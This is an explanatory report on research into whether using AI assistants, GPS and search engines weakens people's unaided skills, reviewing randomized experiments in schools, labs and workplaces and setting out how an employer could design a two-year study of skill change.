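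About three years later, they invited all 50 back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first test had declined more in drawing maps (correlation −0.52) and in the second round of re-paired paths (−0.68), which also tested whether people learned from their mistakes. The first round showed no link (0.05). Seven of the 22 comparisons between GPS use and change in performance were statistically significant, more than chance would usually produce, but a sample of 13 is too small for precise estimates. By the standard formula, allowing for the two factors the researchers adjusted for, the true correlation for map drawing could lie between −0.85 and +0.12.

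Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline. If poor navigators were simply using GPS more, they say, heavier users would have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they did not. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. In the first maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but did worse once the paths changed. In the second, the ratings were unrelated to performance. Poor navigators could therefore have used GPS more without rating themselves as worse.

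Later studies have also linked dependence on GPS to weaker spatial abilities. *How is GPS used?* reviews several of them and suggests that people who rely on GPS may not exercise their navigation skills. The review also links GPS dependence to anxiety about finding the way, which may itself be a reason people use GPS. The evidence fits deskilling, but the only study here that followed individual drivers had 13 participants.

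### Search engines and memory

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known experiments on search engines and memory in 2011. In one, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the trivia recalled less of it than those who expected the computer to erase it. This is a simple form of cognitive offloading.

In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues failed to replicate another of the experiments. In the original, hard questions had seemed to make people think of computers, which slowed them down when they had to name the colour of computer-related words. The failure casts doubt on the claim that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something. The replication didn't directly test whether people remember less of what a computer has saved. Even if they do, remembering fewer trivia statements for a few minutes doesn't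 show that their memory has got worse.

Search engines can also widen what people know and help them direct their own studies, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*. Similarly, a calculator can reduce someone's practice in arithmetic while freeing her to work on a harder problem.

### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

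Like chatbots, earlier digital tools could cause harm by replacing practice. If the GPS findings are right, a tool may weaken only the ability it replaces. That would also fit the results on ageing, since many narrow skills could weaken without general impairment.

A chatbot, however, can stand in for many abilities. A driver who relied on GPS in 2015 still had to write her own emails, plan her own holidays and work out why the boiler had stopped. ChatGPT can help with all three. Chen and colleagues point out that this breadth makes it hard to tell which skills generative AI might affect. They add that, unlike a calculator, it can come up with ideas and construct arguments, and that it keeps improving, so people may hand over skills next year that they still practise this year.

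The comparison groups also differ. Older people who stayed offline in the 2010s missed out on video calls, online banking and electronic reminders, and Benge and Scullin think that social contact and reminders may be part of why technology users did better. Someone who avoids chatbots today can still have all of these. Chatbots may also provide less social contact than those earlier tools, at least for older people. In the British survey, only one of the 35 AI users who described their use said it was for socialising.

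Chatbots are also much better for learning than navigation devices. Spoken directions don't explain why a driver should turn left, but a chatbot can explain its answer, set an exercise and correct the user's work. United Nations University puts tutoring at about 10% of all ChatGPT messages. However, someone who asks a chatbot only for answers is using it much as a driver uses spoken directions.

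## Experiments that decide who gets AI

People usually decide for themselves whether to use a satnav or a chatbot, and users differ from non-users. Researchers can instead assign the tool by lottery. Suppose an insurer has 200 analysts and picks 100 at random to receive Copilot. Strong writers, keen learners and parents of new babies will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, even if the insurer doesn't know who they are. If the groups later score differently on a test taken without AI, neither selection nor reverse causation can explain the gap.

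Even when people are assigned to groups at random, chance can produce a gap between the groups' averages. With n people in each group, the standard error of that gap is about √(2/n) standard deviations. For 100 analysts per group that is 0.14, so chance will rarely produce a gap larger than 0.28. With 26 per group, that threshold rises to about 0.55.

Researchers also have to compare the groups as the lottery assigned them. If 30 of the 100 analysts given Copilot never open it, dropping them leaves only the 70 who chose to use it, which brings back selection bias. Keeping them dilutes the measured effect. If each of the 70 lost 5 points, the group's average would fall by only 3.5. People who quit before the final test can cause similar bias, and researchers have no final scores for them.

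Even when an experiment assigns AI at random, it may not resemble working life. Many of the best-known experiments last about an hour. Most teach people something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) than about losing a skill after years of use. Participants may have no reason to care about the task. The AI group also loses access to AI just before the test, often without warning, so a low score may partly reflect irritation.

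### Fractions after ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen 191 had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants earned the same fee whatever their score and could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping was a sign that they had stopped trying.

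People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. People with the assistant could pass by copying its answers, so the rule removed 26% of the people without AI (43 of 163) and only 3% of those with it (6 of 191).

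The uneven exclusions could account for the whole gap. If everyone the researchers removed would have failed all three final problems, including them would lower the solve rate to 54% for people without AI (0.74 × 120 ÷ 163) and 55% for people with it (0.57 × 185 ÷ 191). That assumption is harsh, but people who had solved fewer than three of 12 problems would probably not have done well on the last three.

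Liu and colleagues pointed out this flaw and ran Experiment 2 with 667 people to fix it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded 41 people from each group who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. The people without AI also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the assistant. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.36. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

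Experiment 2 gives the better estimate of the loss, which was about a third as large as in Experiment 1. The evidence that people gave up more often comes mainly from Experiments 1 and 3. In Experiment 3, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. After losing the assistant, the AI group solved 76% of the questions and the others solved 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the others 1%, although the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

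Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group may have lacked a warm-up or put in less effort. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems, while many people with AI had copied the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. They tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

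### Learning a programming tool with an assistant

The coding trial at Anthropic used a task closer to real work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a 14-question quiz on Trio, which they took without AI.

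Shen and Tamkin's result is usually reported as a quiz score of 50% with AI against 67% without it, or "17% lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 25%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that the group with AI scored lower. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 by the usual formula, so the true loss could be small or very large.

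The programmers with the AI assistant learned somewhat less and worked only slightly faster. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although all of them completed both tasks and four of the 26 without it ran out of time. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin counted a median of one error per person with AI and three without. Programmers without AI ran into more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio and had to work out what had gone wrong. That could explain why the groups differed most on questions about finding errors, but the researchers didn't assign errors at random.

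Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep a comparison group away from AI. In two early trials on another recruitment site, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. The researchers switched sites and watched the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people to work without AI, and some may have ignored them. Secret chatbot use by the comparison group would make the measured loss too small if it happened during practice and too large if it happened on the final problems.

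The programmers spent about an hour with Trio and had no job that required it. An employee who needs the tool every week would have many more chances to learn it, and more reason to. However, Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that write whole programs, since people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

### School mathematics with two versions of GPT-4

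*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the field experiment in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Whole classes got the same version of the tool, which stops pupils from sharing an assistant with classmates who aren't supposed to have one. It also makes the results less certain than randomizing a thousand pupils individually would, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together.

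The 17% loss was only about 5 points out of 100. Contractor and Reyes report it as 0.19 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of exam scores was about 28 points. For a 5-point loss to equal 17%, pupils without AI must have averaged around 31. In the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues, the mathematics loss was similar in percentage terms but more than four times as large in standard deviations, so a percentage alone can hide a difference of this size.

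The version of the tutor that withheld solutions gave hints written by teachers. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Their exam scores were 0.01 standard deviations below those of pupils without AI, so the extra practice problems they solved didn't lead to better exam results.

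Liu and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test.

### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-debated study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, which measures how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them.

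In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had used nothing wrote with it. Only this session could show an effect that lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged than Kosmyna and colleagues expected, an effect the researchers called "cognitive debt". But only 18 people took part, about nine in each group. Other researchers have since applied the debt metaphor to programmers and whole teams, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* shows.

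Kosmyna's team reported that the earlier differences did not fully disappear after the switch. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt that the data can support this. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people. The analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how Kosmyna's team had corrected for that number. Without any correction, about 50 tests could come out significant by chance. The original paper is also inconsistent about who quoted their essays more accurately in the fourth session. According to the results section, it was the people who had switched away from ChatGPT, but according to the discussion, it was the others.

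Participants had already written about the topics in the fourth session, so familiarity could have changed their brain activity or their writing. Stanković and colleagues recommend comparing them with people who return to a familiar topic and keep the same tool. They add that lower connectivity might reflect a change in attention or strategy, or less motivation. People who paste in a chatbot's sentences will naturally find them harder to quote. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as people who had used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that all outside help builds up a debt. The first three sessions therefore provide some evidence about how people behave while they write with ChatGPT, but the fourth provides almost no reliable evidence about lasting harm.

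### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes got a positive result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and staff watched the rooms. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later they came back for an unannounced second test and essay, again without AI.

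Students without AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. Some summaries, including the one by Riva and colleagues, give 0.27. About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. If the whole gain came from them, they gained about 10 points on average (7.2 ÷ 0.7). Students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher than the others, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the gain.

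A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.44, so the gain may have lasted, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The unaided essays were also 0.24 standard deviations better, with similar uncertainty.

Students in the AI group cheated more often on the first test, perhaps because the chatbot was still open on their screens. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to cheating, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody cheated in the second session a week later, so this doesn't affect the result from that session.

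The time limit may explain much of why the Middlebury experiment found a gain while others found losses. Both groups at Middlebury spent about the same time on the task, and those with AI moved some of it from writing to reading and searching. The researchers also told participants that their main job was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to hurry, and Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whatever they scored. A student at home who can finish an essay in ten minutes with ChatGPT may well stop there, so the gain at Middlebury shows what AI can add when people don't use it to save time. This is a comparison between experiments, and participants weren't randomly assigned a reason to learn.

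Across 14 other experiments, all with students, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average therefore leaves out the programmers and the online adults who did worse. It also combines very different results. Dental students in Wuhan who had ChatGPT as well as training videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical skills test than those with only the videos. But 69 children learning Python with an AI code generator did 1.67 standard deviations better during training and no better on a test straight afterwards.

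Teaching with a specially designed AI tool can also work. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters, which is long enough for novelty to wear off. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the students did better in supervised exams. However, lecturers who design a tool may also think harder about their teaching. The trial measured the combined effect of the tool and any such change in teaching, so the gain may not carry over to a chatbot that an employer simply makes available.

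### Experiments with working adults

Experiments with workers rarely end by testing what participants can do without AI. Dillon and colleagues randomised access to Copilot among 7,137 workers for six months, longer than nearly all the other experiments, but they measured work patterns, such as time spent on email. They did not test unassisted skill, so their results can't show whether it improved or declined.

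Wiles and colleagues (2026) tested this with management consultants. Trattner (2026) reports in *Verification Learning Theory* that consultants with GPT-4 did data-science tasks better while they had it. When they later answered questions without it, they knew about as much as consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Shen and Tamkin quote the researchers as calling this kind of help an "exoskeleton", meaning that it makes people more capable only while they use it.

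In Riva and colleagues' three-month experiment with patent lawyers, by contrast, the seniors improved at unassisted work. The juniors' drafts improved more while they had the assistant, but on average the juniors kept none of that improvement when they worked without it. Employers who looked for the biggest improvement in drafts would have picked the juniors.

Dropout and small groups limit what that experiment can show. The lottery balanced the groups with and without AI across all 133 lawyers, but not necessarily across the 91 who completed everything. Splitting those 91 by seniority also leaves few people in each group. If about a third of them worked without AI, as the original draw implies, that is about 30 people, perhaps 15 juniors and 15 seniors.

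The lottery also didn't decide who was senior, so it can show that the assistant helped senior lawyers but not why. They may have known enough to learn from a good draft, argued with the assistant more, or had more patience for the final test.

Other studies suggest that less experienced people can keep some of what they gain from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite Cruces and colleagues (2026), who found that adults with less education kept part of their improvement on a later task without AI, as newer customer-support agents seem to have done during outages. Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) report that law students who used AI early on later did better without it. Because the results are mixed, seniority alone is a poor guide to who will learn.

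### Asking for answers or asking for hints

What people ask AI for may matter more than whether they have it. At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
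| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| *No access (comparison group)* | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people without access, and those who asked for answers did 12 points worse. Researchers assigned access by lottery, but participants chose what to ask the assistant. The people who asked for hints may have done better than those who asked for answers because they were more able or more willing to work, not because asking for hints protected them.

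The people who never used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than people without access. Since they didn't use AI, this gap must come from selection, meaning they were already better at fractions or more determined, apart from some luck in a group of 37. The gap between the people who asked for answers and those without access was also 12 points, so selection could produce much of the pattern in the table. The four groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems can't separate people who are fairly good at fractions from people who are very good.

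The Anthropic trial has the same weakness with far fewer people. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of the patterns, with four people each, participants had the assistant write or fix their code, and the group averages on the quiz ranged from 24% to 39%. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, three who asked for code with explanations averaged 68%, and two who had the code written and then asked about it averaged 86%. The seven who asked about concepts did about as well as programmers without AI, so using it this way may have avoided a loss but didn't produce a visible gain.

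At Middlebury, only about 9% of the AI users (roughly seven students) had it write for them without also asking it to explain things. Their first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later the advantage was gone. The students who asked for both explanations and text had the highest scores on the first test. If delegating the writing were harmful by itself, they should have scored lower than the students who asked only for explanations.

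*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts all three experiments in one category, in which researchers randomized access to AI but only observed how people used it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same distinction in the Anthropic trial, treating the average loss as causal and the differences between patterns of use as descriptive. So many experiments randomize only access because researchers can't control what people ask the AI. An instruction to ask only for hints, for example, is hard to enforce when participants can just ask for the answer.

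Researchers can still change how tempting it is to ask for the answer. In logic puzzles designed by Wu and colleagues, each request for AI help revealed the position of one object, and people lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per request, depending on the group they were randomly assigned to. People with the smaller deduction asked about twice as often (6.7 requests against 3.3). Between the first and last rounds, they improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.66 for people with the larger deduction and 1.95 for people without AI. This order is what we would expect if easy help replaces practice. But the difference between the smaller-deduction group and the group without AI passed only a lenient statistical test, and with about 40 people in each group, we can't conclude much more from the experiment.

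Other researchers have randomised the design of the tool or the advice that comes with it. Contractor and Reyes identify six such experiments, by Bastani, Gallegos, Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner and Franco, each with colleagues.

| Experiment | What the lottery decided | Effect of steering on later scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani | A tutor that gave hints or one that gave answers | +0.18 standard deviations |
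| Gallegos | Whether students got written guidance | +0.22 |
| Hou | Whether students got a structured set of prompts | +0.78 |
| Kreijkes | Whether pupils had to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Bassner | A tutor that guided students or ordinary ChatGPT | No detectable difference |
| Franco | Whether students got written guidance | No gain |

Four of the six experiments found that steering people away from ready-made answers helped them later, which is better evidence than any comparison of people who chose for themselves how to use AI. The largest effect comes from one of the smallest experiments, in which Hou and colleagues divided 95 undergraduates among three groups. Steering also changes several things at once. For example, Bastani's hint tutor withheld solutions and gave hints that teachers had prepared, and either could explain the result.

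Franco and colleagues ran an experiment with 572 students at the University of Nottingham who were learning Esperanto. Students who pasted a lot of questions into ChatGPT scored below those without AI. Written guidance on using AI to learn reduced the pasting but didn't raise exam scores. The guidance may have been too weak to change how students studied. Some of the heavy pasters may also have been struggling already and would have done badly without AI.

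## How to design a workplace study of skill change

An employer about to buy an AI assistant can run a longer experiment than most researchers, because it decides who gets the tool first and will still employ many of the same people two years later. Suppose an insurer plans to give Copilot to its 1,200 claims analysts, who work in 120 teams of ten, and wants to know whether using it will change how well they work without it.

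The insurer puts the teams in random order. The first 40 get the assistant straight away, the next 40 after a year and the last 40 after two years. Every analyst takes a test without AI before the rollout and again 3, 12 and 24 months later. The 12-month and 24-month tests take place just before the second and third groups get the assistant.

| Test | First 40 teams | Next 40 teams | Last 40 teams |
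|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | No assistant | No assistant | No assistant |
| 3 months | 3 months' use | No assistant | No assistant |
| 12 months | 12 months' use | No assistant | No assistant |
| 24 months | 24 months' use | 12 months' use | No assistant |

At each date, the researchers compare the change in scores between teams with and without the assistant (difference-in-differences).

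### Choosing the skills that still matter

The insurer should test the skills it would miss if Copilot broke down or made a mistake. Analysts will still need to notice that a total is wrong, judge whether a jump in water-damage claims is unusual, and decide what belongs in a report, even if they never format a table by hand again. Senior analysts can choose which skills to test better than the software's supplier, which has an interest in the result.

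A general test of critical thinking would let the insurer compare its staff with other people, but analysts could get much worse at reading claims without their scores changing. Work records take no extra staff time, but after the rollout they measure only performance with AI. A sample of real work tasks done without AI comes closest to measuring what the insurer wants to know, but someone has to write and mark the tasks.

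Planted errors make a checking test easy to mark. The researchers give analysts a stack of claims summaries, some of them faulty, and ask which ones are wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms as well as missed errors, because an analyst who rejected every summary would otherwise look perfect. It combines the two in one score:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases flagged)

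Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. An analyst who catches 80% of errors but flags 30% of correct summaries scores about 1.4. An analyst who catches 60% and flags only 5% scores about 1.9, so she is better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

Marking a written report takes judgment. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), his registered plan for the experiment, Autor had two raters independently score each draft on five qualities, such as technical accuracy and clarity, without knowing who had used AI. The insurer could also ask analysts to explain a report they have just finished. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people answered a work email, some with AI. Then, without AI, they had to imagine that their boss, who hadn't read the reply, was asking what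 had caused the problem.

A trial run with a few teams will show whether the test works. If experienced analysts get almost everything right, the test can't detect an improvement. If juniors do as well as people with ten years' experience, it probably measures something other than job skill.

### Testing everyone before the rollout

The insurer could skip the first test and rely on the lottery to make the groups similar. That would save 1,200 people an afternoon, but the study would need roughly twice as many analysts. Old reports could also serve as a baseline, much as Autor planned to collect at least five patents from each firm from before it had the tool. But some of the insurer's old reports may contain text from private ChatGPT accounts. At the first test, the researchers should ask analysts about earlier AI use, because the study can measure only what Copilot adds to their existing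 habits.

The insurer should give the first test before it draws lots. An analyst who has just learned that she must wait two years might refuse the test or make little effort, and the groups would then differ from the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a protocol for testing what people retain after AI has helped them check claims, also places the draw after the first test.

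Some analysts may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced software developers to work on their own projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. A growing share of the developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR was measuring speed, not skill, and it had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. But refusals would be a bigger problem in a skills study if the people who had lost the most skill were the most likely to refuse.

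The insurer can reduce refusals by holding the test in paid working hours, keeping it short and promising that managers won't see the scores. It could make the test compulsory, but people can still attend without trying. If whole teams stay away, or if more of the staff who have the assistant refuse at each round, the results describe only the people who were willing to take the test.

### How many analysts the study needs

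The insurer first has to decide how small a change it wants to detect. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move an analyst from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. To detect it by comparing two equal groups, the researchers need

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Adding 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that a real loss of this size would produce a significant result in 80% of studies. The 2 at the front accounts for chance variation in both groups' averages.

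Adjusting for first-test scores reduces this number because they capture much of the difference between analysts. If first and later scores correlate at 0.7, the first test accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in the later one. Only the remaining 51% adds noise to the comparison, so the study needs 392 × 0.51, or about 200 people per group. A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for tests two years apart, and a short test may not reach it even when repeated after a week.

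Randomly assigning whole teams increases the required sample size again, because ten analysts who share a manager provide less information than ten from different teams. If differences between teams account for 5% of the variation in scores (an intra-team correlation of 0.05), the standard correction for teams of ten is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45. The study then needs 200 × 1.45 = 290 analysts, or 29 teams, per group.

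Some analysts will miss the later tests. Trattner suggests dividing the number needed per group by the share of people the researchers expect to return. If they expect 80% to return, that gives 363 per group, but that is enough only on average, and the insurer's 400 leaves a margin.

The number depends heavily on each assumption:

| Change to the plan | Analysts needed per group, before dropout |
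|---|---|
| As above | 290 |
| Drawing lots for individuals, not teams | 200 |
| First and later scores correlate at 0.5 | about 430 |
| Detecting a loss of 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,160 |
| Drawing lots for offices of 100, with the same 0.05 correlation | about 1,190 |

Few employers have 1,200 people in one job. A firm that splits 300 analysts into two equal groups could detect a loss of about 0.28 standard deviations, before allowing for dropout. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in studies of students' ordinary AI use, which requires thousands of people. Several smaller firms could run the same study together.

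Published studies differ in how they plan their sample sizes. *Designing Against Deskilling* needed only 139 people per group because it randomly assigned individuals, aimed to detect a larger effect (0.3) and used a one-sided test. A one-sided test looks for change in only one direction, so an insurer that used one to look for harm could not also test for a benefit. Three registered plans leave the field for the smallest detectable effect blank: Autor's plan, Chen and Yu's *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities* (2025), and Bloom and Moore's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (2026).

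A study that reports results separately for juniors and seniors needs a large enough sample in each group. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase for less experienced doctors and 688 for experienced ones, to detect a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,376 per phase for a rise of that size, which is the planned total for both groups combined. Because they analysed the groups separately, the plan gave each group only about a 50% chance of showing such a rise.

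### Deciding who gets the assistant first

Randomly assigning individuals would require fewer people, but an analyst with Copilot could easily draft a report for a colleague without it. Randomly assigning whole offices would prevent most of this sharing but require a much larger study. Assigning teams is a reasonable compromise if they rarely work together. Bloom and Moore describe a large technology firm that gave AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff. It also assigned each customer to one of the two groups, so that no customer dealt with staff from both.

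Letting eager teams go first would bring back selection bias, although it would be easier. Giving everyone the assistant at once would be easier still, but without a waiting group for comparison, researchers couldn't tell what would have changed anyway.

In a staggered rollout, more teams have the assistant by the end, but everyone is also two years older, so the effects of the assistant can be confused with those of time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore proposes adjusting for both the date and how long each team has had the assistant. At 24 months, the second 40 teams have had it for a year, as the first teams had at 12 months. If the two groups' results differ at those points, the software or the way people use it may have changed.

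The weakest part of the plan is asking 400 analysts to wait two years for the assistant. If the insurer finds that too long, it can give the assistant to all the remaining teams after one year. The 24-month test would then compare two years of use with one, so it would show only what the second year added.

Some waiting analysts will use AI anyway. Suppose that 80% of analysts on the first teams use Copilot, and 30% of those on the waiting teams use chatbots on private accounts, with about the same effect on their skills. The groups then differ by 50 percentage points in AI use, so the measured effect is half the true one, and detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting the full effect would. An anonymous survey or a sudden change in the length or style of a waiting team's reports can reveal private AI use. Disciplining people for it would mostly teach them to hide it. The researchers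 should count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to and report how much AI each group used.

If most of the waiting analysts already use AI, the insurer can randomise how they use it instead of whether they have access. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave all 388 participants at a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied only the instructions for using it. A protocol that required pairs to use AI together was associated with lower-quality documents. This design can show which way of using AI does less harm, but not how AI affects skills compared with no AI. The insurer could also keep some of everyone's work free of AI, as the Japanese hospital in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* did by installing its software in half the examination rooms.

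### Recording what analysts hand over

Copilot's logs can show how often each analyst uses it, which people often misreport. The researchers also need to know which parts of the work analysts hand over to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* suggests recording who does the planning, writing, checking and correcting in each exchange. These records could show, for example, that an analyst who wrote her own drafts in January and asked Copilot to check them was having Copilot write them by June and checking them herself.

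Software can sort thousands of conversations into such categories, but people must first check that it sorts them correctly. The same paper describes a failed pilot that sorted job tasks by the opening verb of each description. Two people who read the full text agreed well with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately with the verb-based sorting (0.49).

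Logging can also change the behavior it records. Analysts who think their manager reads their prompts may use a private account for awkward questions. If Copilot use is low but analysts are writing longer reports in less time, the logs are probably missing some of their AI use.

Logs can't show that one way of using Copilot is better for skills, because analysts choose how they use it. To test this, the insurer could also randomly assign how analysts use Copilot. Trattner's protocol compares an assistant that gives its verdict first with one that shows the evidence and asks for the person's judgment before revealing the verdict. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner suggests asking questions that people can't answer by copying the verdict. For example, if Copilot calls a claim suspicious, the analyst might have to pick which change in the facts would make it acceptable. He predicts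 that such questions help people keep the skill, but has tested the idea only in simulations.

### Testing again after 3, 12 and 24 months

The three-month test can detect early changes in attention or effort, and the later tests can detect losses that build up slowly, as they did among the Chinese pupils.

Analysts remember questions, so each test needs new ones of equal difficulty. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) used a second test that partly overlapped with the first. Shared questions help researchers check that two versions are equally hard, but analysts may score higher the second time because they remember them. A safer method is to write four versions and give each to a random quarter of the analysts at every date, with nobody taking the same version twice. If everyone took the same version at three months and it happened to be hard, the whole firm would seem to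 have lost skill. A study by Trattner of 552 American adults had this problem. Each stage used its own fixed set of health claims, so he could compare the groups but not tell whether anyone had improved or declined.

Even when the questions are new, people get practice at the format, and taking the test may remind analysts to keep their skills up. If the waiting teams' scores climb at every round, practice is the likely reason. The researchers could leave a random third of the teams out of the three-month test and see whether those teams score lower at 12 months.

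Announcing the date in advance and starting with a few warm-up cases should reduce irritation at losing Copilot for the afternoon. Very easy cases help to tell lost skill from lack of effort, because an experienced analyst who gets those wrong isn't trying. Liu and colleagues used skipped questions as a sign of giving up, so a rise in them is another warning of low effort. A small payment for correct answers, as in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gives people a reason to try. Chen and colleagues plan to tell students that their essays will be ranked against one another, which may work in a laboratory but would be a bad idea for an employer.

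The researchers also have to prevent participants from using AI during the test. Chen and Yu limit how often participants can switch screens, but participants could still use AI on a phone. Testing in a supervised room is more reliable, though harder to arrange for people who work from home.

Trattner distinguishes between testing how well people later work without AI, compared with people who practised differently, and testing how much the tool helps them now. He measures the second by giving people some cases with the tool and some without. In his study, people who saw the AI's verdict first judged 88.6% of claims correctly with it and 69.2% without. But everyone had done the assisted claims first, so part of the 19-point gap could be due to tiredness or practice. To avoid this, the insurer should decide at random which cases come with Copilot.

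A large gap between scores with and without AI doesn't prove that anyone has lost skill. Suppose that after a year, analysts with Copilot score 70% without it and 90% with it, and the teams still waiting for it also score 70%. The firm now depends on the software for its best work, but the analysts are as capable without it as their colleagues who never had it. In *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, Lippens and Van der Linden (2026) likewise plan to analyse productivity separately from performance on a memory task that people do after losing access to AI.

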